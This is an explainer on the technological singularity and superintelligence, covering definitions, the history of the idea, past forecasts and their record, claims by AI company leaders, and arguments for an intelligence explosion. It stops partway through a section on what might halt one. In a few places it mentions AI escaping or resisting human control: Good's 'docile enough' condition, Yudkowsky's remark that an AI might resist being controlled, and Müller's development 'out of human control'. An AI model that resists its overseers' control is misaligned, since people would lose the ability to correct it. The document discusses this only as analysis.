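# Predictions of a singularity and their link to superintelligence

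## What do "singularity" and "superintelligence" mean?

A technological singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes too fast for people to foresee or direct. Most people who predict one expect it soon after superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all intellectual work. They reason that designing AI is itself intellectual work, so once machines do it better than people, machines will build the next machines, and progress will no longer be limited by the speed of human researchers. No superintelligence exists as of late 2026, so these claims are all predictions. Much of the disagreement about them comes from people using the same words for different things.

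### The basic terms

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which applies the term to any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field of interest. The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. A machine that outdid the best physicists at physics, the best lawyers at law and the best generals at strategy would qualify.

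Bostrom's definition doesn't specify what the intellect is made of. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, listed four possible routes to superhuman intelligence: computers, large networks together with their users, very close links between people and machines, and biological improvement of the brain. Writers today almost always mean AI. Vinge also distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like ours on faster hardware, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that is better in kind. At a million times human speed, a weakly superhuman mind would live through a year in about half a minute. Vinge suspected that speed alone would never produce strong superhumanity. He asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast for a thousand dog years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Forecasters need a threshold they can put a date on, so they use a plainer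 working definition, "top-expert-dominating AI", which is AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Human-level AI matches people across intellectual work. A hospital, a law firm and a physics department could each use it where they would otherwise have hired a person. Surveys of AI researchers use a more exact notion, "high-level machine intelligence", which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Machine abilities are uneven, so by the time the weakest reaches human level, many others will be far beyond it. The distance between "human-level AI" and "superintelligence" therefore depends partly on how strictly one defines human-level AI.

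Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which then do the same. The word "self" is used loosely. In a typical case, an AI would find a cheaper way to train models, its developer would use that method to train a successor, and the successor would find a further saving. An intelligence explosion is AI-driven acceleration of AI progress that fits years of advances into months or less. Recursive self-improvement does not guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the gains may shrink. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the previous one, the process can continue forever without producing a system more than about 21% better than the first.

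Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and "fast" or "slow" describes how long it takes. Vinge (2005) wrote that a hard (fast) takeoff would take a few days or even hours, and a soft (slow) one would take years. Someone can expect an intelligence explosion without expecting a fast takeoff. According to *What are the differences between a singularity …*, an explainer on the Effective Altruism Forum, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an explosion is "very likely" but predicts a slow takeoff. The explainer adds that a fast takeoff does not strictly need recursive self-improvement, since human engineers might produce a big enough leap by ordinary work.

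A timeline is a forecast of when a stated capability will arrive, usually given as a probability for each year, such as a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2040. Timelines are separate from takeoff speeds. Someone may think that human-level AI is fifty years away and that superintelligence would follow within a week.

### Where the word came from

The word "singularity" came into this subject through an obituary of John von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory and of computing, who died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life as people knew it could not go on. Ulam described the conversation in only one sentence, following a remark of von Neumann's that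 humanity might one day lose its present scientific curiosity. The passage does not discuss intelligent machines, and it is unclear which of the two men chose the phrase.

Vinge brought intelligent machines into the idea of a singularity. In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he remembered first using "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In a short piece for *Omni* magazine in January 1983, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a turning point as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". Vinge, a novelist, complained that to set a story more than a century ahead, a writer now needed a nuclear war in between, to hold progress back enough for the world to remain intelligible.

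Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a NASA symposium, set out the version of the idea that has lasted. Vinge quoted Ulam's sentence about von Neumann as a forerunner but thought von Neumann had ordinary progress in mind. Vinge saw superhuman intellect as the essence of the singularity. Without it, he expected more new technology than society could ever properly absorb.

### What the comparisons were meant to convey

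In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops being well behaved. The function 1/x is smooth everywhere except at zero. It grows without limit close to zero and has no value at zero. A technology whose quality was proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is today's date and T is a fixed future date, would become infinitely good at T. Exponential growth has no singularity. A quantity that doubles every two years becomes enormous, but it is finite on every date, and no point on its curve differs in kind from any other.

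In a 1998 exchange with critics, Vinge explained that by "singularity" he meant a place where "a smooth simple model fails" and people need a more complicated description. He did not mean a curve that goes to infinity, as some readers have assumed, and he conceded that the suggestion of infinity was probably the term's greatest weakness.

The comparison with physics is about prediction. According to general relativity, the centre of a black hole is a point of infinite density, where the theory's equations stop giving answers. An essay from the Long Now Foundation explains Vinge's metaphor with Stephen Hawking's line that at such a point "the laws of science and our ability to predict the future would break down".

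Vinge was inconsistent about how completely our ability to predict the future would break down at the singularity. In a 1995 *Wired* interview, kept in Elon University's collection of old predictions, he called things "completely unknowable beyond that point". Three years later, the economist Robin Hanson objected that "unknowable" had become a mental block for people trying to think about the future. Vinge then defended a milder claim, that progress would become "qualitatively less understandable" than in the past, and Hanson found little to object to in that. Yet in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge (2007) again said that later events are as unimaginable to us as opera is to a flatworm. The milder claim is easier to defend. It is also more useful, because if we could know nothing about what follows the singularity, we would have no grounds for preferring one way of getting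 there to another.

### Three ideas under one name

By the 2000s people were using "singularity" for at least three theses. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), an AI theorist and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, distinguished them and identified a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim in each.

Accelerating change is the thesis he associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In this view, technology helps create more technology, so it advances faster now than it did five hundred years ago, and people who judge the future by their own recent past will expect too little change. The strong version of the thesis adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a technology such as AI will arrive. The usual example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every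 two years.

Vinge argued that there is a limit to how far we can predict the future, which Yudkowsky called the Event Horizon after the boundary of a black hole. He reasoned that human brains have produced all progress so far, so when technology improves on human intelligence, the future will differ in kind from anything in the past. In the strong form of the thesis, predicting a superhuman mind takes a mind at least as capable, so the future beyond that point is absolutely unpredictable. Yudkowsky gave the example of chess, where knowing Deep Blue's next move requires playing at Deep Blue's level. But some predictions don't require that skill, since even a beginner who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can safely predict that it will win.

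The British mathematician I. J. Good and Yudkowsky both argued for an intelligence explosion. Their thesis is that intelligence produces technology, so a technology that creates greater intelligence starts a feedback loop. In the strong version of the thesis, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process rapidly reaches superintelligence before it meets any physical limit.

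Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support each other, while the strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to describe the year 2099 is claiming to foresee what superhuman minds will do, which is impossible under the strong form of Vinge's thesis. The forecaster also assumes that chips will keep improving at a pace set by human engineers after humans have stopped designing them, which contradicts the strong form of the intelligence explosion claim.

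Any one of these theses could also come true without the others. Technology might keep accelerating for a century while AI remains a useful tool that never redesigns itself. A single discovery about algorithms might start an intelligence explosion even if hardware progress stalled. Researchers might build a superhuman mind that no one understands but that finds its own design too hard to improve. Evidence for one thesis is therefore weak evidence for the others. For example, a steady trend in chip prices does not show that an intelligence explosion is coming.

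Later writers define "singularity" in different ways. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, treats it as the same thing as an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise to superintelligence as each generation of systems creates a more intelligent one. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, uses the word only for what comes after that rise, a sharp turn beyond which AI development is out of human control and hard to predict. Bostrom mostly avoids the word, and at the start of his book he sets aside "the miscellaneous notions sometimes gathered under the rubric of 'the singularity'".

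### Which comes first?

Even people who mean an intelligence explosion disagree about what starts it. In 1965, Good started with an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it designs better ones, and the explosion follows. Vinge kept this order in 1993, with superhuman intelligence arriving before runaway progress.

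Most recent forecasts reverse the order: an AI that can do AI research triggers the intelligence explosion, and superintelligence is the result. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, by the research group Forethought, takes a similar view and describes three feedback loops that AI could come to drive: better AI software, better chip technology, and greater chip production. Forethought expects AI to take over the software loop first. That loop also has the shortest delays, because each round requires training a new model, while each round of chip production requires building factories. An explosion might run on software improvements alone, or it might also need better chip technology, or all three loops.

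In that picture, the acceleration can begin before any machine is better than people at everything. Such forecasts usually start with a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. That system could still be mediocre at running a hospital or writing a novel.

The two orders can be compatible. Acceleration could begin while AI still trails people in most fields, lead to superintelligence, and then continue, in which case Good described the later part of the process. But the warning sign on Good's account would be a machine that surpasses people generally, whereas if the recent forecasters are right, the first signs would appear earlier, as faster research inside the companies that build AI.

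### The two links

The prediction that human-level AI will lead to a singularity has two steps. Human-level AI first leads to superintelligence, which then transforms the world. The philosopher Max More criticised both steps in the 1998 exchange. Vinge's reply quoted More's version of them, in which superintelligence will follow human-level AI "quickly and almost automatically", and once greater-than-human intelligence exists, everything will change within hours, days or at most a few weeks.

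Either link could hold without the other. Human-level AI might build a superintelligence within a year, and that superintelligence might design a hundred promising drugs in an afternoon, but the drugs could still need years of clinical trials, and people would still have to build the factories. Or AI might reach human level and stay there because further improvement proves too hard. The world might still change a great deal without superintelligence, since a developer could run millions of copies of a human-level worker, and that change would not depend on either link.

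People also disagree about which step in the argument is least plausible. Human-level AI seemed fairly plausible to More, but the step from there to superintelligence seemed much more remote. Vinge reported that most people he met instead doubted that a machine could match a human at all, but accepted the rest fairly easily once they had granted that.

Both links are claims about timing as well as possibility. Hanson, arguing against Vinge, wrote that most thoughtful people would accept that our descendants might build superhuman AI and an unimaginable world given a billion years. Vinge's radical claim was that superhuman AI would arrive within decades and the unimaginable world within a few years after that. If either link took fifty years, people would have time to foresee and direct much of what happened, and there would be no singularity, however capable the machines eventually became.

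## Who has predicted a singularity, and for when?

People have predicted dates for a singularity, or for the machine they expected to cause one, since at least 1960. Some of those dates have passed, and others fall within the next twenty years. The forecasters' methods matter more than their dates, because some of the old mistakes would also undermine a forecast made today.

### A curve with an end date

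The oldest of these dates was Friday, 13 November 2026, and it had nothing to do with computers. Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, gathered 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted a curve to them. Models of animal populations usually assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle multiply until they have to compete, and then their number levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues suspected that people are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming whatever holds it back. They therefore let the growth rate per person rise with the number of people, N:

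dN/dt = a·N^(1 + 1/k)

The solution is N = K/(T − t)^k, where t is today's date, and it becomes infinite at the date T. In the best fit, k was 0.99, so population is almost exactly inversely proportional to the time remaining, and each doubling takes about half of the time that is left. The fit put T at 2026.87, plus or minus 5.5 years. That is in mid-November, but the margin is too wide for the day to mean anything. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explained to Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that 13 November was a joke because it was von Foerster's birthday.

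The curve matched two thousand years of estimates with a typical error of about 7%. It stayed accurate for three decades after publication, giving about 5.5 billion people for 1993, close to the true figure. After that it went badly wrong. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculated that under the formula the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The formula predicted that the population would pass 8 billion in about 2004, but this happened in 2022. Cohen attributes the error to von Foerster not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children.

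The curve fit population data closely for a long period, but it depended on a loop in which more people meant more inventions, and more inventions let still more people live. It stopped applying when inventions kept coming but people no longer turned them into larger families. Rocha (2026), who discussed the 1960 paper with von Foerster, describes it as tongue-in-cheek in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* and takes it as a warning against extrapolating the behaviour of systems that regulate themselves. The 1960 paper itself proposed a regulator, a "peoplo-stat" that would hold the average family to just above two children.

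The same growth law has since come back in discussions of AI. Scott Alexander's blog post *1960* (2019) argues that slower population growth in effect cancelled a singularity. It adds that AI might revive it, because AI could turn money into researchers without waiting for anyone to grow up. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026), written a month before von Foerster's date, points out that the population is still finite and that researchers now apply this kind of growth to software. These researchers treat the infinity as the point where their model breaks down, not as a prediction of infinite progress.

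### From people to machines

Five years after von Foerster's forecast, I. J. Good judged in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. He thought that designing it would require a better understanding of the brain, of human thought or of both, and much of the paper is a theory of how the brain works. He gave much less support for the date. In *How We're Predicting AI*, a study of past AI forecasts, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) cite an earlier forecast of Good's, from 1962, as an example of a prediction based on the predictor's feelings. The century ended without an ultraintelligent machine, so the prediction failed. Good's argument about what the machine would do once it existed did not depend on the date.

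Ray Solomonoff, who had worked for decades on the mathematics of machine learning, did much more to justify his forecast. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, asked what would happen once machines could do computer science. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting people and machines together, with the human community equal to 1. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, and R the rate of spending on artificial computer scientists. Then:

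dc/dt = R·x

d(ln x)/dt = A·c

The first equation means that money buys more machine researchers as computing gets cheaper. The second means that computing gets cheaper faster when more researchers are working on it. Solomonoff chose A so that a purely human community would double the computing power per dollar every four years, as it was then doing. Together the equations give

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

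and for large c the growth rate is proportional to c². Von Foerster's curve, with k close to 1, has population growing in proportion to N², so this is nearly the same law with machines in place of children. It too reaches infinity on a definite date. If people spend enough each year to add a tenth of the original community at starting prices, the wait is about 11 years. Cutting the spending to a tenth of that only stretches the wait to about 21 years, because most of the growth comes from the feedback.

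To get a calendar date, Solomonoff guessed that hardware equal to a human brain cost $10 million in 1985. Ten thousand of these, which he used to represent the whole research community, would have cost $100 billion. If that cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million in 2025, and with spending of $10 million a year, the infinity would follow in about 2036. He did not believe in the infinity, and wrote that such results in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. But he thought the research community could easily grow a hundredfold, and then people would have to absorb a century of inventions in one year.

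Besides cheap hardware, Solomonoff needed a general theory of problem solving. He called this the most critical bottleneck and thought it could take from 1 to 50 years, with 2 to 25 much more likely. He expected machines to need another five to ten years to be able to improve themselves and understand English, and a few more to reach human ability in several fields. Matching the whole community would take about ten more years, followed by the 11 years of explosive growth. If "a few" means three, the last of these periods would end between 2016 and 2044 on his likelier figures, and in 2069 at the latest. His forecast is still open, partly because he acknowledged how little he knew.

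### Dating AI by its hardware

Most of the famous dates come from simpler reasoning. A forecaster estimates how much computing the brain does, extends the trend in computer hardware until a machine can do as much, and expects human-level AI at about that time. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, estimated the brain's computing power by comparing the retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, and then scaling up. In 1988 he predicted computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), an anonymous online list, counts the prediction as failed but his hardware extrapolation as right. This makes the prediction a fairly good test of whether human-level AI arrives once the hardware is powerful enough. It didn't, because nobody in 2010 knew how to program or train a machine to use that power. In 1998 Bostrom also compared computers with the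 brain, and argued for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of this century, which ends in a few years.

Vernor Vinge's 1993 essay predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, also largely because hardware had improved so steadily for decades. A critic, Charles Platt, had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge gave calendar dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Vinge stood by that schedule in a conference talk, *The Technological Singularity* (2010), and still thought a singularity was the most likely outcome short of a catastrophe. The Archive counts his thirty-year prediction as false because the period ended in 2023, though the range he gave runs to 2030.

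The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the best-known prediction, a singularity in 2045, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and repeated it in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). He bases the date on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that evolutionary processes speed up because each stage supplies the tools for the next. Engineers use today's computers to design better ones, for example, and success attracts money that pays for faster work. Any one technology eventually reaches its limits, but Kurzweil argues that another then takes over, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes and integrated circuits replaced separate transistors. He concludes that the overall trend continues and that even its doubling time gets shorter.

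Kurzweil based his date of 2045 on projected growth in computing power. He estimated that a human brain performs 10^16 calculations per second and that all human brains together perform 10^26. He projected that $1,000 would buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s. If the world then spent a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines would perform 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times as many as all human brains combined. Kurzweil judged this change profound enough to call the singularity.

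The forecaster has to choose the multiple, because the arithmetic doesn't determine it. Choosing a million instead of a billion would have given a date several years earlier. The trend could also change. Solomonoff, who relied on the same succession of technologies, admitted that beyond the next few he had only a faith based on past performance. The "law" is a generalisation from past cases, and Armstrong and Sotala remark that the main evidence for the accuracy of an earlier version was Kurzweil's own expertise.

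But the biggest gap is between computing power and ability. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish "grind", progress that comes from a lot of work and money, from "insight", progress that needs a new idea. People forecast grind fairly well. Moore's law is the best example, because it averages the efforts of many engineers. They forecast insight badly, and Armstrong and Sotala gave the example of the Riemann hypothesis, since nobody could predict when it would be solved. A hardware trend can predict when AI will arrive only if reaching AI takes grind alone, and most people who argue from Moore's law never show that it does. Kurzweil's prediction of a singularity in 2045 is still open, as is his prediction that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires conversing well enough to be mistaken for a person. Even if either comes true, that won't show that hardware was the reason.

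### How good is the record?

Armstrong and Sotala analyzed 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for something like human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. The predicted years varied widely, and were often half a century apart. The clearest pattern was that 34 of the 95 placed AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of the prediction. One cynical explanation is that predicting AI in about twenty years makes the predictor's work seem important, but nobody can check the prediction during the predictor's career. Another popular theory, that people expect AI just in time to save them from dying, found little support. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

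A spreadsheet mistake produced Armstrong and Sotala's most striking claim, that experts predicted no differently from anyone else. Grace (2016) points out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the data had no column for expertise. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how each person reached the prediction, so Kurzweil and Good each appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error. When Armstrong sorted the predictors properly, the groups did differ. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% expected it in 10 to 25 years, against 27% of other AI researchers, 47% of futurists and 13% of everyone else. The groups are very small, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but people who had chosen to build general AI were clearly more optimistic than other AI researchers.

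Before Grace found the mistake, her research group had removed duplicates and other doubtful entries from the collection, which left 65 predictions. In AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, people writing before 2000 and people writing afterwards expected AI about equally far in the future, as one would expect if people always predicted AI in twenty or thirty years. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the predictions were made within twenty years of each other. By contrast, according to *2022 AI expert survey results* (2022), surveyed researchers' combined estimate moved from 2061 to 2059 in six years, so the expected wait shrank by eight years.

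Public predictions are also a biased sample. AI Impacts found that they ran roughly a decade earlier than surveys of similar people. The likely reason, suggested by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is that people who think AI is imminent are more likely to announce it than people who think it is far off. This is a good reason to estimate somewhat later dates than the ones heard most often.

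Until human-level AI exists, a prediction can only fail by being too early, so the record of failures is one-sided. Someone who said in 1970 that AI would take three hundred years may be badly wrong, but can't be counted as a failure yet. If human-level AI arrives in 2035, the same record will show many people who were too early and many who were too late. Past failures do count against anyone who is sure of a date. Armstrong and Sotala's explanation for them is that experts learn to judge well when they get quick, clear feedback, and nobody gets any on a machine that has never existed. They concluded that people should be much less certain, which means taking both earlier and later dates seriously. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined five well-known cases, including Kurzweil's, and again found that experts were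 overconfident and that explicit models did better than unaided judgement.

How much of this applies to a forecast made now depends on its method. A date based on intuition, or on chip prices alone, deserves about as much trust as it did in 1988. But forecasters today can measure working systems every few months and quickly check their short-range predictions. Good and Moravec had no such feedback, since they were guessing about a machine that nobody knew how to build.

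### Company leaders who say it has begun

Some leaders of AI companies now describe the singularity as already under way. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." The rest of the essay was milder. Altman wrote that AI was already making researchers more productive, which he called a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement, and he expected people to get used to each advance as it came. He also thought that systems able to find new insights would probably arrive in 2026, and they did. In *Will AI kill us all*, the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) describes OpenAI's AI-generated solution, announced that September, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Klainerman quotes Altman's line about the takeoff but is unconvinced by it. He argues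 that proving theorems is different from inventing theories, and that no AI system yet keeps improving itself without human direction.

By 2026 Altman had gone further, saying on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*). Elon Musk said in February 2025 that we were "on the event horizon of the singularity", and in 2026 he said "We are in the Singularity" because AI "is already superhuman at many things". AI is superhuman at many things, but that falls well short of superintelligence.

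Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, was more cautious. He said that we are "standing in the foothills of the singularity", which implies that it is still to come but leaves open when. Axios reported the remark as he stopped running the laboratory day to day and became its chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, with a focus on human-level AI.

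Whether Altman and Musk are right depends heavily on how the singularity is defined. Axios describes it as the moment when machines begin accelerating their own evolution. AI already helps with AI research, so by that definition the singularity has arguably started. If it means change too fast for people to foresee or direct, the same article contains evidence against them, since people still choose the research goals, check the results and run the computing infrastructure. Vinge named years so that others could tell whether he was wrong, but Altman's and Musk's statements that the singularity is already here can't be checked that way.

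All three men also gain if the public believes them. OpenAI sells AI and needs investors to pay for enormous amounts of computing. Musk controls an AI company that competes with OpenAI for customers and capital. Alphabet sells AI too, and Google is backing Discovery Loop, a startup that aims to automate machine-learning research. Investors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into another startup, Recursive Superintelligence, which is devoted to self-improving AI. But the heads of these companies see their strongest models months before outsiders do, so they may know something the public does not. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has the same commercial interest and early access, but he avoids the word "singularity" and prefers "the AI exponential". His company still says that its model Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering.

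## Why would superintelligence lead to a singularity?

I. J. Good gave the basic argument in one paragraph of a 1965 paper. He argued that an ultraintelligent machine, one better than any person at every intellectual activity, would also be better at designing machines. The machines it designed could then design even better ones, in an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later quotations of the paragraph often leave out this condition.

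In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) had already described the process in more practical terms. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would then cost many times more, but one with a baby Newton's would cost only slightly more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. He expected science to then advance faster than ever before, with major advances in medicine every month. He guessed that this would happen in 1978.

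Much depends on how much it would cost to go from a machine with ordinary human ability to a far better one. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a person, because people already have an easier way of making human brains. Good replied, without giving evidence for the figure, that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price.

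He also wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow from the first ultraintelligent machine. It follows only with some further premises, which he left unstated in that paragraph:

- People can build a machine that surpasses them at everything in the first place.
- Surpassing any one person at design is enough. Large teams build AI, using chips and tools that other companies make, so a machine could be a better engineer than anyone alive and still make slower progress than the company that built it.
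- Each new machine is good enough at design to make another improvement of similar size.
- The machine or its owners choose to build the successor, and have the means to do it.
- Each round is short. If every new design took thirty years, machines would still leave people behind eventually, but nobody would call it an explosion.

Good had considered some of these elsewhere. In 1962 he allowed that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, and suggested in a note that a brain with too many neurons might become "mentally unbalanced", just as companies and countries can grow too large to organise. He thought there was probably no ceiling, but wrote that if there were, the main hope of an explosion in science would be specially bred human geniuses.

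### Three steps to superintelligence

The philosopher David Chalmers rebuilt the argument in 2010 so that opponents could see which premise they had to deny. Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++" is his term for superintelligence, which he places at least as far above the most intelligent person as that person is above a mouse. He then argues:

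1. Before long, there will be AI.
2. Soon after there is AI, there will be AI+.
3. Soon after there is AI+, there will be AI++.

Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", that is, if nothing stops people or machines from using their abilities. If all three premises are true, superintelligence will come.

Chalmers's time limits are generous. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, although he thinks "within years" would be reasonable for the later steps. The long limits make his premises easier to accept but weaken his conclusion. If human-level AI arrived in 2200 and superintelligence in 2260, he would have been right, and people would have had two generations to see it coming. His conclusion leads to a singularity, in the sense of change too fast to foresee or direct, only with a separate argument about speed.

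Chalmers gives two arguments for the first premise, that there will be human-level AI. One is that the brain is a machine, and people should eventually be able to simulate any machine closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The other is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Without human-level AI, an intelligence explosion would normally never start. Chalmers allows for exceptions, since a system below human level might already be able to improve itself, and people might enhance their own brains until they could build systems they can't build now.

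The second premise depends on how people make the first human-level AI. They need what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that getting better at conceiving them doesn't make them geniuses. Brain simulation has the same weakness, because a more exact copy of an ordinary brain is no more intelligent. It could still help, for example if researchers ran the simulated brains very fast and had them look for another method. Machine learning is extendible, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers build today's leading AI systems by machine learning and have kept improving them in both ways, so the premise looks more likely to be true than it did in 2010. If it were false, machines would stop at about our level, and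 there would be no superintelligence.

### Does each improvement pay for the next?

The third premise describes the explosion. Suppose people build a system 10% more intelligent than they are. It is better than they are at designing systems, so it should be able to design one they could not. If each successor is 10% more intelligent than the system before it, the 49th system is over a hundred times as intelligent as people, a level Chalmers offers as a possible threshold for superintelligence.

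The series depends on an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis, which is that whenever intelligence rises, skill at designing intelligent systems rises in proportion. In this example, the thesis only has to hold for 49 generations of one kind of system, not for every kind of mind or forever. But if it fails early, the conclusion fails too, even if every machine is better than the one before. For example, if each gain were only half the previous one, the series would soon level off.

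Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. The thesis would also fail if intelligence had a ceiling not far above us, or if more intelligent systems were not better designers. He replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop near a ceiling. He adds that fairly small differences between people already make a large difference to what they design, since Turing designed a computer and an average person designs nothing of that importance. But Turing worked before anyone had built an electronic computer, so his example shows that ability matters, not whether each good design leaves a harder problem for the next designer. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad also attacks the claim that recursive self-improvement would lead to accelerating growth in intelligence.

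The result can also depend on how intelligence is measured, because "10% more intelligent" only means something on a scale. On a logarithmic scale, for instance, equal percentage gains become equal steps, so each step is a smaller percentage of the total than the last. Chalmers accepts this and asks only for a scale that roughly matches what people ordinarily mean by intelligence.

He also shows how to make the argument without measuring intelligence. This version needs one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a connection between that ability and the ones people care about, such as science. If AI became ever better at programming AI but no better at anything else, there would be no singularity, because the world outside the laboratory would be much the same. The connection can be indirect. For example, a brilliant programmer with no talent for chemistry might still be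 able to write a program that is good at chemistry.

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, treated the proportionality thesis as a question about the return on investment. An AI can use its thinking to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, each of which lets it do more thinking, and the question is how much more. He illustrated this with the first artificial nuclear chain reaction, in Chicago on 2 December 1942. The important number was k, the average number of new neutrons that resulted from each neutron in the pile. Enrico Fermi's team drew out a neutron-absorbing rod a few inches at a time, and each time the neutron level rose and then settled. When they drew it out another foot, k rose to 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until they shut the reaction down.

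Someone watching only the instruments would have seen small rises that always levelled off, and would have had no reason to expect the last one to be different. Fermi did expect it, because he understood uranium. Nobody understands intelligence that well, which is why Yudkowsky thought precise predictions were out of reach. The growth was slow only because a small share of the neutrons come out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of growth therefore depends on both the size of the return and the delay before it arrives. For an AI, a better algorithm might bring gains within days, while a better chip has to be manufactured first. Yudkowsky did not offer the pile as evidence about AI, and he noted a large difference between them, that an AI might resist being controlled and uranium does not.

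Yudkowsky described what would follow from three ranges of k. If k is below 1, the result is a "fizzle". Many problems in computer science need exponentially more computing power for each equal gain, so an AI might get back only the logarithm of the work it puts in. An investment of 1,000 units would then return about 6.91. Reinvesting that would raise the return to about 6.915, and further rounds would add almost nothing. If k is slightly above 1, as it seems to have been for the world economy, the result is "combustion". AI gradually takes over more of the world's thinking and growth speeds up, but no single AI contributes more than a small part. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to Robin Hanson, who predicted a world economy that doubles in somewhere between a month and a year. If k is well above 1 and delays are short, the result is an "explosion", in which one system can improve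 itself enormously before it has to wait for any new factory.

Yudkowsky supported the last of these with evidence from human evolution. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so intelligence does not seem to have become drastically harder to improve as it rose. He also argued that past economic growth is a poor guide, because people have never been able to use its gains to improve their own brains. Farming, science and computers made us richer but did not speed up our neurons, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to upgrade itself. The second argument is stronger, and Yudkowsky himself called his version of the first "incredibly oversimplified".

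The evolutionary argument is also weak because it draws on brains shaped by natural selection, and engineers improving a program may face quite different difficulties. Yudkowsky left the size of the returns as an open problem, and economists have since tried to estimate it as a single number, r.

### Would anyone stop it?

Machines might be able to build better machines and still not do so. Chalmers uses the term "defeater" for anything that prevents intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. He deliberately kept the definition narrow, because if it covered anything that prevents a singularity, he would be arguing only that a singularity will happen unless something prevents it. Diminishing returns are not a defeater under this definition, because they take away the ability itself.

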